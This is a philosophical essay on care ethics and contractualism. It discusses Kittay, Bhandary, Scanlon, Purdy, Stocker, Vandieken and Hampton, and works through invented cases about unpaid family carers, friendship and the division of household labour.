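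Nussbaum raises a more general objection. She thinks Kittay wants to replace the social goal of independence with a picture of the state as a universal mother, and she argues that people with disabilities need liberty and the chance to plan their lives as well as care. But she also observes that Kittay recommends familiar liberal policies. Kittay's most controversial proposal is to pay people who look after dependants at home, whatever their other income. A liberal could support this because it would treat carers as workers and give them more choice about how to live. Nussbaum would keep a liberal theory and add care to its list of basic goods. If Kittay's policies are a fair guide, she and Nussbaum disagree much less about what a society should do for carers than about which picture of a citizen should come first.

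### Liberal replies from Baehr and Bhandary

Kittay restated her criticism in *The Dependency Critique of Rawlsian Equality* (2020), and the philosopher Amy Baehr answered her in the same volume on behalf of feminist liberals. Baehr has also written about care and political constructivism, Rawls's method of working out principles of justice from ideas that citizens of a democracy already share. A liberal who uses this method can adjust the original position if its parties have no reason to think about carers. She can change what they know or whom they represent, because the device was only meant to express the idea that citizens are equals.

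Rawls's later work gives this kind of reply some support. In remarks quoted in the University of Waterloo notes, he says that if women are unequal mainly because they do more of the work of raising children, a society should either equalise the work or compensate women for it. He mentions a proposal to give a wife who raises the children an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. This would improve the position of the banker's wife if her husband left. It would do nothing for Ellen if she were single, and little for a woman whose husband earned hardly anything. The carer's income would also still depend on one other person's, so the proposal would reduce secondary dependency without ending it. Kittay's doulia is better in this respect because the whole society provides the support.

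Asha Bhandary, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, offers the most developed liberal reply. In her article *Dependency in Justice* (2010), she accepts a modified version of some of Kittay's revisions to Rawls and rejects the others as incompatible with his theory. She also argues that the rejected revisions would not include people who are utterly dependent, although this was one of the reasons for making them. In her book *Freedom to Care* (2020), she develops a form of social contract theory for judging how a society distributes care.

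This theory has two levels. On the first, imaginary parties in a modified original position choose principles for sharing out care that would be acceptable from any social position. The second level concerns real people, including the philosopher who imagines the parties. She can easily get things wrong if the people around her think it natural for daughters-in-law to do the nursing. Bhandary therefore wants schools to teach what she calls autonomy skills, so that people can recognise their own interests and speak up for them. She also wants schools to teach boys to look after others.

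Bhandary (2021), in *The theory of liberal dependency care*, defends making the imaginary parties self-interested on the grounds that a theory whose parties already put other people first may build some people's exploitation into its foundations. She doesn't think that real people are self-interested or that they should be. Her argument is good, and Kittay's account of the transparent self makes it stronger, because the qualities that make someone a good carer can make her a poor negotiator on her own behalf. If carers bargained as transparent selves, they would ask for what their charges needed and might forget to ask for a day off.

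Bhandary also wants people to see who is doing the work. Her "arrow of care map" tracks who gives care to whom and how much, so that investigators can compare the figures by race, sex and other characteristics. When a Filipino man looks after a white woman with Alzheimer's disease, for example, the map gives them a reason to ask who is looking after his own mother. It can also show whose needs go unrecognised. Bhandary cites research in which Black children in the United States had more symptoms of ADHD than white children but received the diagnosis far less often.

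If too few people chose to be carers even after these reforms, Bhandary would set up a national care corps and, if necessary, conscript people into it. She prefers open conscription to quiet pressure on women of colour. Engster thinks her approach offers little except coercion to secure enough care, and that her moral premises are too thin to guarantee decent care for everyone. Conscription is at least fairer than leaving the work to whoever feels most guilty. But a conscript who resents the work may do it badly, and the dependant who has to let him wash her can object to that. It seems better to try higher pay first, although Bhandary thinks a care corps would do more to change which racial groups do the work.

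Wolf makes a different criticism in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*. He argues that she, like Rawls, leaves people who need lifelong care unrepresented when the parties choose the principles, which gives their claim to care a lower priority. He compares this to Hume's image of justice as an arch in which every stone has to help hold up the rest, leaving no place for someone who is too weak to contribute.

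Bhandary replies that the principles also protect people other than the parties who choose them. She asks whether the whole system is fair, and doesn't require each person to put in as much as they take out. But she won't stop counting contributions altogether, especially when philosophers have only just begun to notice how much women of colour contribute. For the claims of disabled people, she relies on the conviction that all humans have a claim to care. She treats this as what Rawls calls a considered judgement, a moral conviction firm enough that principles should fit it.

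The reply shows that her theory doesn't exclude disabled people. But their claim now comes from the considered judgement and not from the agreement, so Wolf still seems right that the contract doesn't explain it. Stark's proposal, which Bhandary says she follows on this point, had much the same problem. Bhandary would do better to limit the role of contribution. Who does the work matters when a society decides how to share the burden of care, but it needn't matter when the society decides who should receive care.

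### Seventy hours a week

Scanlon's test can show why a carer has a claim to support without appealing to a third moral power or a new primary good. In an invented case, Joan has a second stroke and now needs 70 hours of care a week. Under one principle, Ellen does all of it unpaid, while under another, 1,000 households, including Ellen's, share the cost of paid carers at 20 euros an hour. This costs 1,400 euros a week, or 1.40 euros per household.

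| | Ellen does it all | The households share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | 70 hours from her daughter | 70 hours from paid carers, and visits from Ellen |
| Ellen | ten hours' work every day, unpaid | 1.40 euros a week |
| Each other household | nothing | 1.40 euros a week |
| Paid carers | no job | a job at 20 euros an hour |

Caring for someone ten hours a day, seven days a week, leaves no room for a job. Ellen would lose her wages and part of her pension, and she would depend on a husband, savings or the state. She would hardly see her friends, and she would not know when the caring would end. All of these count as generic reasons.

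Nobody would bear a burden as heavy as this under the second principle. The other 999 households would each pay about 73 euros a year, and their number doesn't strengthen their case. Joan may prefer her daughter to strangers, but if the carers are kind and Ellen visits often, Joan would lose much less than Ellen would under the first principle. The paid carers have no serious complaint as long as their hours and pay are decent. Ellen can therefore reasonably reject the first principle.

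Adding up the money alone would not produce this result, because at 20 euros an hour, Joan needs 1,400 euros' worth of work a week under either arrangement. Under the first, one person does all of it unpaid.

The case is harder than the figure of 1.40 euros suggests, because other people will need care too. Scanlon tests principles for general use, so we have to count everything they would require. If twenty people in the same 1,000 households each needed 70 hours, every household would pay 28 euros a week, or nearly 1,500 euros a year. That is still a lighter burden than Ellen's, but a family living on 300 euros a week would have to go without things they need. They could reasonably reject a flat charge in favour of one that rose with income. The households would also benefit from the arrangement, since any of them might later include someone who needs care, as Joan does, or someone who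 provides it, as Ellen does.

The paid carers deserve more attention than the table gives them. Reiheld warns that families often relieve an unpaid carer by passing the burden to a badly paid one. Home care aides in the United States earned an average of $9.75 an hour in 2014, and many such workers are migrants with little legal protection. If the households cut the rate to 7 euros, each would pay 49 cents a week. A carer who had to live on 7 euros an hour could reasonably reject that rate, because paying her properly would cost each household only 91 cents more. Kittay now thinks, for a similar reason, that doulia extends across borders, since a migrant carer may have left her own children with a relative whom nobody supports.

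Mixed arrangements may pass the test too. Ellen could do 20 hours and the households could pay for 50, at a cost of one euro each, or Peter could come home for part of the year.

### Objecting on someone else's behalf

Suppose the town decides to save money by paying for 50 hours instead of 70, and leaves Joan alone for nearly three hours every afternoon. Ellen is furious because Joan will lie there frightened, unable to reach the phone. Ellen's own burden hasn't changed, because she has told the town that she can't do more.

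On Scanlon's test this objection belongs to Joan, because she bears the burden. She can make it herself, or through a trustee if the second stroke has left her unable to speak, and it counts in full either way. It is probably strong enough to defeat the cut. Ellen also has an objection, since she will spend every afternoon worrying, but it is weaker than her mother's. A contractualist therefore reaches the right answer by dividing what Ellen feels into two complaints and assigning the stronger one to Joan.

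Kittay would probably say that this misdescribes Ellen, whose complaint is about her mother. It would sound odd for Ellen to tell the town that the cut was unfair because it would ruin her afternoons. The contractualist can agree, since a theory of what makes the cut wrong doesn't have to tell Ellen what to say at the meeting. Treating the objection as Joan's own also means that it counts just as much if she has no daughter to be angry for her. But the town may not hear it. If Joan can't speak, Ellen may be the only person who knows what the afternoons are like, and she may be too tired to go to the meeting. A town that wants to know what people could reasonably reject therefore has to ask carers such as Ellen, at a time when someone else can sit with Joan.

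Separating the two complaints is most useful when the carer's interests conflict with the dependant's. Suppose Ellen has been looking after Joan under the mixed arrangement for three years and wants a fortnight away. Joan would have to go to a care home, where she would be confused and unhappy. If Ellen thinks only of what her mother needs, she will stay. Scanlon's test considers Ellen's needs separately. Two unhappy weeks in a decent home would be bad for Joan, but a rule that never allowed carers a rest would burden Ellen more, and in time she would look after Joan less well. Ellen can reasonably reject that rule even if she would never think of complaining about it.

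### A daughter who wants to do the caring

Suppose instead that Ellen doesn't want the paid carers. She wants to look after her mother herself for what may be the last year of Joan's life, and Joan wants this too. The test allows her to volunteer. Ellen could reject the first principle because it required her to do the work and offered her nothing in return.

She may still need support. If the households will pay strangers 20 euros an hour but won't pay a daughter, she can look after her mother only by giving up her income. She can reasonably reject this rule, because a rule that let her take the money would cost each household the same 1.40 euros. Refusing to pay her because she would do it for nothing uses her love for her mother as a reason to leave her poor, which is the kind of arrangement the philosopher Jean Hampton designed a contract test to expose. So far contractualism agrees with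 Kittay, who thinks people have a right to be able to care for those closest to them and a right to give the work up.

It is harder to say whether Ellen's choice is free. She may have grown up in a family where sons went abroad and daughters stayed near. Bhandary argues that we can't tell who really wants to be a carer until we have corrected the injustices behind people's existing choices. She is probably right about societies as a whole, but Joan may have only a year to live, and Ellen can't wait for the reforms. It would be insulting to refuse Ellen the money because a different upbringing might have led her to want something else. The town can give her a real alternative by offering paid carers whenever she asks and helping her go back to work afterwards.

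Paying relatives may also cause a harm that is hard to account for under Scanlon's test. If thousands of daughters take the payment and few sons do, employers may stop promoting women in their fifties because they expect them to leave soon. Each woman who never meant to leave then loses a little, perhaps one promotion. Ellen would lose much more if the payment stopped, and because the test compares people one at a time, her objection prevails however many other women are affected. Kittay and Bhandary both care about this larger pattern. A contractualist can reply that the women have a better complaint against the employers than against Ellen, and that the town should pay sons on the same terms and encourage them to apply. This may not be enough if families keep asking their daughters first.

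## Whether contractualism leaves room for love and friendship

Suppose the town pays Joan's carers properly and Ellen gets her fortnight away. Nobody can reasonably reject this arrangement, even if no one in it loves Joan. Peter might phone every Sunday because he accepts that he owes his mother a call, but feel nothing when she answers. Care ethicists think something is morally lacking here. A contractualist can agree, but reply that contractualism was never meant to cover it.

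### What Scanlon leaves out

Scanlon first presented contractualism, in a 1982 paper, as an account of morality as a whole. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), he recalls that by the time he wrote *What We Owe to Each Other* he had noticed several moral faults that the theory didn't cover, including not caring about developing one's talents, failing to care about one's children, and some attitudes towards sex. He therefore limited the theory to narrow morality, the part that concerns what we owe to each other. He doesn't think people misuse the word "moral" when they apply it more widely.

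Limiting contractualism to one part of morality fully answers a critic who says the theory must be false because it can't explain why a father should love his daughter. A theory of contract law isn't refuted by its failure to explain burglary. But care ethicists mostly complained that philosophers treated one part of morality as the whole. Scanlon has conceded that his theory describes only a part. He still has to show that this part is a natural one, and not, as the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested, just whatever his theory happens to fit.

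Scanlon's answer to Parfit relies on remorse. He finds that we have different reasons to care about having committed these different faults, and concludes that the faults belong to different subjects. But this test gives an awkward result in the case of children. A man of sixty who never developed his talent for the piano may feel that he has wasted something, but nobody has a complaint against him. Another man fed, clothed and schooled his daughter but never took any interest in her. If he feels remorse at sixty, it will probably be about what he did to her, and she has a complaint that he can't answer. His fault looks more like breaking a promise than neglecting a talent.

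Scanlon can include some of this in his theory. Adams (2001) points out in *Scanlon's Contractualism* that Scanlon thinks we owe a good deal to our friends and children, although friendship and parenthood require more than that. Contractualists can also require parents to try to give a child affection, as they could in reply to Baier, but they can't require parents to feel it. Narrow morality therefore covers only part of parenthood. It includes a father's efforts but not his love, although his daughter is unlikely to think of these as separate subjects.

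Narrow morality counts only reasons that come from the claims and interests of individuals. In *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, Everson (2007) asks why a verdict reached in this way should be a moral one. He compares it to counting only the interests of our own family. By that standard, it would be wrong not to bribe a university to favour your brother. But you don't owe your brother a bribe, and he has no complaint if you refuse. We can't learn what you owe him from the family-only verdict, because working that out requires considering people outside the family too.

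Everson thinks Scanlon's restriction has the same defect. Suppose a council could save some drivers' lives by felling the ancient trees along a road. He argues that if the council ignores the trees' beauty, it can't even settle what it owes the drivers.

The parallel is weaker than it looks. A family-only morality leaves out the objections of some people, such as the applicant who loses her place to your brother, whereas Scanlon's theory counts everyone's, including the objection that a principle would stop someone from living by values they have reason to hold. But Everson's argument shows that narrow morality can't be separated from the rest. Suppose a woman has told a neighbour that she will help him paint his kitchen on Saturday, and on Friday night her brother's wife leaves him. How firmly she is bound to the neighbour surely depends on how much her brother matters to her and how much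 he needs her, so a theory of what she owes the neighbour has to account for love.

### Why love might have to give way

Scanlon also holds that what we owe to each other takes priority over all our other reasons, including those that are moral only in the wider sense. This makes the limit on his theory much less reassuring to a care ethicist, because if love lies outside narrow morality, it has to give way whenever the two conflict.

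Adams divides Scanlon's defence of this priority into three parts. First, Scanlon argues that narrow morality makes room for other values. People have good reason to want friends, so they could reasonably reject a principle that required them to be strictly neutral between friends and strangers. Second, he appeals to the importance of being able to justify ourselves to others, and of the interests that moral principles protect. Third, he argues that other values, properly understood, already give way to what we owe to each other.

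The third part depends on an example in which you need a kidney and a friend would be willing to steal one for you from a stranger. Scanlon thinks you would find this unnerving, because your friend leaves your own kidneys alone "only because he happens to like you". He argues that a real friend sees you as a person with rights, and must therefore see strangers the same way. Such a friend gives up no part of friendship by refusing to steal for you.

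The example is persuasive about people who steal kidneys, but less so about the claim that friendship gives nobody any reason to do wrong. A father might be able to move his daughter up a transplant list by lying to her doctors about her symptoms. He ought not to do it, because another child would lose her place, but it would be strange to tell him that his love for his daughter gave him no reason to lie. If he tells the truth and she dies waiting, he has given up something for the other child's sake. Scanlon needs only the weaker claim that a loving father can refuse to lie without loving his daughter any less, which seems true.

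### Purdy on okay friends and good friends

Purdy (2023), in *A Critique of Scanlon's Contractualism*, grants that a friendship that always gives way to morality will never conflict with it, but she doubts that it would be much of a friendship. A colleague who sits with you at lunch but wouldn't read a draft of your paper may be an okay friend. A good friend would read the draft, and a best friend would also fetch you from the airport at two in the morning. Scanlon could easily make room for a friendship that asked only that you volunteer for the same shift at a charity. But Purdy argues that he can make room for good friendship only by accepting that it permits some acts that would otherwise be wrong.

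She tests this with an example. Abby is about to lose a kidney and Bane is about to break a leg. Both are strangers, and you can save only one of them, with little sacrifice. Scanlon accepts a principle of rescue on which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if doing so requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice, and he thinks you must help the person facing the worse harm. So you must help Abby. If Bane were instead your friend Bruce, it seems permissible to help him rather than Abby. Scanlon would almost certainly want to agree, because letting a friend's leg break is more than a moderate sacrifice.

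Purdy first objects that Scanlon has no explanation of why friendship makes a difference here but not to the theft of a kidney. Scanlon might reply that friendship can excuse us from helping strangers but never allows us to harm them. Purdy gives a counterexample to each half. You may not leave a stranger in the jaws of an alligator to wave to a friend across the lagoon, although you would only be failing to help the stranger. And if you have to tread on somebody's gouty toes, you may tread on a stranger's to spare your friend's, although this harms the stranger.

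She also thinks it is not enough to compare what each person stands to lose. In another of her cases, a friend asks to borrow $50 from you to run her air conditioning during a heat wave, and the same money would buy food and clean water for people who have none. Your friend's discomfort is trivial compared with their hunger, but a rule against lending her the money would be very demanding.

Scanlon can answer some of this with his own argument about privacy, which Purdy reports. Privacy matters, he says, because we need to be able to count on nobody listening to our phone calls, and it isn't enough that nobody happens to. Similarly, if people could take kidneys for their friends, nobody could count on keeping their own, whereas Abby keeps control of her body when you help Bruce. The alligator and toes cases don't seem to need a special formula either. Missing one wave does a friendship no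 harm, and on the path someone's toes will hurt whatever you do. Scanlon accepts that applying principles takes judgement. The loan is harder to explain this way.

Purdy's second objection is that reasonable rejection depends on comparing burdens, and she expects the burden on good friendship to be outweighed nearly every time. If a principle required you to help Abby, you couldn't object that it made friendship impossible, since you could still drive Bruce to the hospital and take him to physical therapy afterwards. You could object only that it stopped you from being as good a friend as you might be, which seems like a complaint about a luxury when compared with the loss of a kidney. On her view, good friendship would be safe only if everyone already had food, water and security.

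In a footnote she allows that contractualism may leave a little more room for parents than for friends. If Bruce were your child, you could plausibly reject a principle that required you to leave him, because a parent who had to do this could hardly be a parent. But she thinks it would probably still be wrong to buy your child luxuries while other people lacked necessities. A devoted parent would then face the same difficulty as a good friend.

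In her comparison, Purdy counts what you would lose as a friend and what Bruce would suffer, but a principle about friends applies to everyone. Nearly all of us have reason to want people who will put us first, and Abby probably has friends too. Under a principle that lets people favour their friends, she loses a kidney today, but she also has people she can rely on when she is ill, broke or stranded. So her objection to the principle is weaker than a comparison of a kidney with a leg suggests. It might still be strong enough, because she can't be sure that her friends will ever be able to help when she needs them.

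This reply is much weaker in the case of the loan. A starving family gains little from a principle that lets people in rich countries favour their friends, since its own friends are probably starving as well. Purdy seems right that contractualism may require people with money to spare to give up some of what they do for those they love. It isn't obvious that care ethics requires less. Hunger is as clear a need as any, and Held wants us to extend care to people abroad. A care ethicist could say that relationships deserve protection for their own sake, without having to outweigh other claims each time, but she would then have to explain this to the starving family.

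### How much priority is left

Purdy notices that Scanlon's arguments fit together oddly. Scanlon thinks friendship helps settle what morality requires, because people can object to principles that leave no room for friendship. But he also describes a good friend as someone who accepts whatever morality requires. If Bruce is such a friend, it is hard to say whether he should even want you to save his leg.

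Adams finds a similar difficulty with values such as nature and art. Respect for a rainforest and what we owe to people each have to leave room for the other. He sees no way to decide which should yield except by thinking carefully about what is reasonable in each case. Adams finds Scanlon's argument about friendship plausible, so he doesn't share Purdy's conclusion. His doubts are about what the priority of narrow morality amounts to.

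If we gave full weight to everything else that matters when working out what we owe to each other, we would rarely find a good reason to go against the result, because any good reason would already have changed it. Adams calls this "a rather humble sort of priority" and observes that any system of weighty ethical considerations could have it. A care ethicist could claim the same for care. She could say that a person who cares well notices when her attention to one patient is unfair to another, and that good care therefore never conflicts with fairness and always comes first. Her claim and Scanlon's would both be true, but neither would show that one side's values were more important than the other's.

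Scanlon wants a stronger priority. He thinks that even after we have shaped our principles in this way, what we owe to others may still conflict with something else of value, and that what we owe should then come first. Adams would settle for the humble priority, because he doesn't see why any such conflicts should remain. If the value of a rainforest gives people reason to protect it, it should give them an equally strong reason to object to principles that forbid them to do so.

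The humble priority is enough to resolve most conflicts between love and duty. The neighbour of the woman who agreed to paint her kitchen couldn't reasonably reject a principle that released people from small promises when someone close to them was in serious trouble, as long as they rang to explain. The woman doesn't have to decide whether her brother outranks her promise, because his need already helps determine what she owes her neighbour. The father whose daughter is on the transplant list gets no such release, because the child who would lose her place has as much at stake as his daughter does.

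Adams also distinguishes having priority from being at the centre of someone's life. He thinks that what we owe to each other is better suited to setting the boundaries of a life than to being its centre. For the centre he suggests virtue, doing good to others or, for a religious believer, the love of God. Someone who organised her life around what she owed to people might never wrong anybody and still leave her friends unsure whether she liked them.

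### The visitor who comes from duty

Michael Stocker gave this worry its best-known form in "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976). He asks you to imagine that you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you once again. Smith has crossed the city to cheer you up, and you tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he is only trying to do his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but then you realise that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, and you were the person who needed cheering up.

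In Michael Stocker's example, Smith visits you in hospital and then tells you he came out of duty. He has done nothing wrong, and the visit may even have done you good, but you had thought he came because of you. It would be no more comforting if a contractualist Smith explained that nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring people to visit the sick. Bernard Williams made a related complaint about impartial morality when he said that a man who asks whether he may save his drowning wife before a stranger has had one thought too many.

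This objection differs from Purdy's, which is that contractualists may have to treat their friends wrongly. Stocker's Smith does the right thing, but his reason spoils the act, so changing what the principles permit would not help him.

Baier thought moral theory had made a more general mistake about emotion. In *The Need for More than Justice* she objected to the assumption that people's feelings don't matter as long as reason controls them. A father needs to be able to control his rage at a screaming baby, but someone bringing up a child also needs to love her, which is different from controlling one's irritation.

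Contractualists can reply that the test need not be what moves anyone. A woman visits her friend in hospital because she misses him and wants to hear how the operation went. When she notices the man in the next bed trying to sleep, she lowers her voice and soon goes home. She visits out of affection, and the thought that the other patient could object affects only how quietly she talks and how long she stays. If she found that her visits were using up the only hour when the man's wife could see him, she would come at another time. Her concern to act justifiably stays in the background and changes what she does only when something is wrong. Peter Railton defended a similar arrangement in 1984 for people who judge actions by their consequences.

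Scanlon's own account of friendship fits this reply. *Value and Friendship* (Hurka 2006) quotes him as saying that someone who values friendship sees reasons "to be loyal, to be concerned with her friends' interests", to stay in touch and to spend time with them. Nothing in the passage suggests that she has to derive these reasons from principles that nobody could reject. Scanlon adds that betraying one friend to make several new ones would not show how much a person valued friendship. A contractualist can therefore visit a friend for the friend's sake, without thinking about contractualism.

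Scanlon still describes friends as people who recognise reasons concerning one another, and Hurka finds this too intellectual. Friends can want each other to be happy without thinking of that happiness as good or as something they have reason to want. Adams makes a similar point about motives in general. Someone may throw a snowball at a tree just because he feels like it, and a friend may well visit the hospital simply because he wants to. More importantly, what we care about affects which reasons we notice and whether they move us. If a father sees that his daughter is lonely, agrees that this is a reason to spend time with her, and stays at his desk, we conclude that he doesn't care enough about her.

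These are criticisms of Scanlon's moral psychology, and he could accept them without changing his test of wrongness, because a person can act justifiably out of love, habit or impulse. The motive objection is therefore less damaging to contractualism than it first appears, provided that checking in the background whether an action is justifiable doesn't itself spoil the friendship.

Most of us would accept a friend whose affection is limited by fairness to others. The woman at the hospital will stay away if her visits turn out to be unfair to somebody, but a friend whose devotion had no such limit would be willing to steal a kidney for us. Williams's husband has one thought too many because he stops to consult morality while his wife is drowning. A husband can save his wife without stopping to think if his concern for strangers would hold him back only when he was about to push one of them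 under.

Baier's criticism is harder to answer, because a moral check that stays in the background is still a form of control. Even if it stops a father from shouting at his daughter, it can't make him glad to see her. A contractualist has to reply that her need for his gladness falls partly outside contractualism, in the wider morality that Scanlon never claimed to explain. This answer about motive therefore depends on whether there are good reasons to limit what we owe each other in this way.

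Duty also leads people to care for others when love can't be relied on to do so. A mother who gets up at three in the morning for the fortieth night running may feel no love at that moment, but she gets up anyway. A patient with no friends is much better off with a volunteer who comes out of duty than with no visitor. Stocker's example is uncomfortable because the patient thought of Smith as a friend and expected him to come as one. A volunteer who says at the start that she visits everyone on the ward on Thursdays disappoints nobody, and after a few months she may start to look forward to the visits.

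### Whether strangers can be moral friends

Scanlon might narrow the gap between duty and friendship by treating morality as a kind of relationship. He thinks the mutual recognition that justification makes possible is worth having for its own sake, though it is much less personal than friendship. If morality is such a relationship, someone who acts from duty is responding to a person, and care ethicists have less reason to call the theory impersonal.

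Samuel Scheffler doubts that there is any such relationship, and *Moral friends?* (Vandieken, 2022) defends the idea against him. John owes his friend Lou a visit in hospital because they are friends. Scheffler thinks we can't explain in the same way why you owe it to a stranger not to step on her foot. He argues that personal relationships involve particular people who share a history, while two strangers only have a property in common. They are like two people of the same height, which gives neither a reason to visit the other.

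Scheffler also argues that mutual recognition is an ideal people might achieve, not a relationship they already have. Vandieken illustrates this with Jane, whom he imagines meeting at a party shortly before she goes into hospital. They both hope to become friends, so he has a reason to visit her. But if he doesn't, she can't complain that he has let her down as a friend, because they aren't friends yet. In the same way, a wish to stand in a good moral relation with people would not show that we already owe them anything.

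Vandieken replies to the second point by separating a relationship from the standards that apply to it. A bad friend is still a friend, but he fails to meet the standards of the friendship. Mutual recognition could likewise be the standard for a moral relationship that everyone is already in, including people who behave badly. Scanlon compares this relationship to the one between parent and child, which exists whatever the two feel about each other.

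Vandieken answers the point about history by looking for relationships that don't need a shared history. Fellow citizens owe it to each other to pay their taxes, for example, although most of them will never meet. Researchers in different countries who are working on the same vaccine may owe each other their data before they know each other's names. A shared history isn't sufficient for a relationship either. Two people may stand next to each other on the underground every morning for years, and even exchange a nod, without having a relationship in the relevant sense.

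The philosopher R. Jay Wallace raises a further doubt, that hardly anyone feels tied to others merely because they are all rational, whereas belonging to a country affects what people enjoy eating and where they feel at home. Vandieken answers that a shared vulnerability ties us to one another, because other people can injure us through their reasons for acting as well as through their actions. He takes an example from Ernst Tugendhat, in which an asylum seeker in Germany needs surgery on his leg and asks a public health officer for a medical note. The officer refuses, reasoning that the man's leg needn't heal because he isn't allowed to work in Germany. The refusal harms the man, and the officer's explanation also insults him by implying that his leg matters only if he can work.

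The example shows that contempt from a stranger can hurt badly, but it less clearly shows that the two people have a relationship. Perhaps the man is insulted simply because the officer owed him respect and withheld it. The duty would then explain the injury, and no relationship would be needed to explain the duty. Vandieken considers this objection and replies that citizens of one country depend on each other to respect their freedom of speech, and aren't vulnerable in the same way to the attitudes of citizens elsewhere, even if everyone has the same right. But this may be true only because people abroad rarely get the chance to silence them. If a foreign official did so during a visit, the insult would be much the same.

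A care ethicist also has reason to hesitate because Vandieken bases the moral relationship on the capacity to understand and respond to reasons, which a newborn baby lacks. He uses the relationship between parent and child to help show that a relationship can exist whatever the parties feel, but if both parties must be rational, a mother and her newborn are not yet in a moral relationship with each other. His account also leaves out the helplessness at the centre of Held's mothering relation. He does keep another feature of that relation, since he says that each of us has a separate moral relationship with every other person, and that none of these people can be replaced by another.

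This may not leave much of a relationship. Everson points out that whether a principle is justifiable can't depend on the understanding or character of the person affected by it, since otherwise we would owe less to people who were slower to follow an argument. That protects such people, but it also gives the individual a smaller part in the moral relationship than in a friendship. Hurka observes that two people who had only read about each other in the newspaper would not be friends, however much each wanted the other to be happy. They would lack the shared past that gives friends a reason to care about each other in particular.

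Vandieken suggests that if someone asks why you are helping a stranger who has been robbed, you could answer, "Because she is my moral fellow!" This is a better answer than quoting a moral law, and the stranger might be glad to hear it. If John gave the same answer when Lou asked why he had come to the hospital, she would have reason to be hurt, because every other patient on the ward is equally his moral fellow.

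## Using a contract test to criticise unfair care

Love can also make people put up with a great deal. A wife who adores her family may do nearly all the work at home and never think of complaining. Several critics, many of them feminists, say that care ethicists cannot explain what is wrong with this, because they praise the devotion that makes it possible.

Some of these critics borrow the term "slave morality" from Nietzsche, who thought that oppressed people tend to turn the traits that keep them subservient into virtues. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Puka, Card and Davion accused care ethics of being a slave morality in the early 1990s. A girl whose parents praise her for never asking for anything may grow up thinking it is selfish to ask. A philosopher who admires her moral voice may be admiring subservience that she learned from her parents.

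Held accepts part of this. She says that too much empathy can lead to a wrongful degree of self-denial, and that we therefore need "an ethics of care, not just care itself". But this leaves open how to tell when self-denial has gone too far. Jean Hampton proposed using an imaginary contract.

### Jake, Amy and Hampton's test

Hampton's "Feminist Contractarianism" (1993) asks whether one can be both a feminist and a contractarian, according to Matravers's review of her essay collection *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*. Hampton approached the question through Jake and Amy, eleven-year-olds who disagreed about whether Heinz should steal the drug. Gilligan reported that an interviewer also asked them how to choose between responsibility to oneself and responsibility to others. Jake said that you go about a quarter to the others and three quarters to yourself. Amy said it depended on the situation.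 She might put herself first if a responsibility was really going to hurt her, but she didn't think a job was as important as somebody you love.

Gilligan heard two moral outlooks in the children's answers, each with something to teach the other. Hampton thought neither was satisfactory. Jake takes other people into account but leaves them the smaller share, and Amy is so ready to look after others that they could easily take advantage of her. To Hampton they sounded like a boy preparing to dominate and a girl preparing to serve. This is a little hard on Amy, who says she would sometimes put herself first. But Hampton's worry doesn't depend on Amy's answers, since plenty of adults give far more than they get and think they are only being good.

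Her test applies to two people already in a relationship. They ask whether both could reasonably accept how the relationship divides burdens and benefits if they were making an informed, unforced agreement and each thought only of his or her own interests. They must leave out any burden or benefit that comes from their affection for each other or from a sense of duty.

Hampton took the idea partly from Gauthier, who remarked in *Morals by Agreement* that fellow feeling exposes people to exploitation because it leads them to go along with practices they would otherwise find too burdensome. But she didn't share his view that morality is a bargain for mutual advantage. She followed Kant in thinking that every person has a worth that doesn't depend on being useful to anybody, and she used the imaginary agreement to test whether people respect that worth. Although she called her view contractarian,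 it is closer to Scanlon's than to Gauthier's.

### A marriage in which one partner does the caring

Suppose Anna and Tom have two small children, and Tom's mother, Rose, who has advanced dementia, lives with them. Tom works 40 hours a week for pay and does 5 hours of work at home. Anna works 15 hours a week for pay and spends another 55 looking after Rose, the children and the house. Tom has a pension and goes cycling on Sundays. Anna has neither a pension nor a free day, but she says she is happy. She loves the children, is fond of Rose, and thinks a wife ought to look after her husband's mother.

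To apply the test, Anna leaves out her pleasure in reading to the children and the guilt she would feel if Rose went into a home. Tom leaves out his affection for Anna. Anna then has a house, a share of Tom's wages and a 70-hour working week. Tom has a 45-hour week, a career that a child's fever never interrupts, and someone who washes his mother. Tom could happily accept this arrangement, but Anna couldn't reasonably accept it, because if he took over 12.5 of her hours, they would both work 57.5.

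The result of the test depends on what Anna compares her position with. If the alternative is divorce, a self-interested Anna might well accept the 70 hours, since she would be poorer on her own. She would have to reason this way if the test were an ordinary bargain, and almost any marriage that was better than poverty would then pass. Hampton avoids this by requiring that the agreement be unforced and by treating the two as having equal worth. Anna must therefore compare the arrangement with other ways of sharing the work within the marriage, not with leaving it.

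Anna does all of this willingly, so Tom isn't coercing her, but a voluntary exchange can still be exploitative. In *Sexual Exploitation and the Social Contract*, Sample argues that contract theorists of all kinds, including Gauthier, Rawls, Scanlon and Hampton, can and should criticise some voluntary exchanges as exploitative. Her subject is sex, but the point holds for housework too. Anna's willingness doesn't show that Tom is treating her fairly, and he may be relying on the fact that she will never object.

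Scanlon's test would probably give the same result. Anna can object to an unfair principle while loving everyone it affects, so she doesn't have to imagine herself as self-interested. But Hampton's version has a practical advantage for someone like Anna, who finds it hard to think about her own interests while thinking about Rose's. Bhandary made her imaginary parties self-interested for much the same reason.

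### What the test leaves out

Critics have called Hampton's view unfeminist. According to *Justice in the family* (2005), they think it is hostile to women's interests and values, and that its instruction to set emotional ties aside is ad hoc. For many people, time with their children is the best part of the week. The critics can say that if Anna may not count that time, she is giving a false account of what she gets from her marriage. The test also seems to treat what she cares about most as a distraction.

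In the article, Radzik defends the test and offers a new justification for it. Another defence is that Anna's emotional rewards don't come from Tom. She would enjoy reading to the children just as much if he did the laundry, so he can't count her enjoyment as something he gives her in return for the extra hours. An employer who paid a nurse less because she loved her patients would be making the same mistake. This gives Hampton a principled reason to set affection aside, and one that serves women's interests rather well.

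But the defence works less well when both people want to do the caring. Suppose Tom and Anna each work 57 hours, but Anna spends most of hers with the children, while Tom works in an office and gets home after the children are asleep, which he minds very much. Anna would surely want to hear this complaint, but he can't raise it under Hampton's test because he minds only out of love for the children. So the test sometimes misses an unfair division of the rewards of care, even though it is good at exposing an unfair division of the work.

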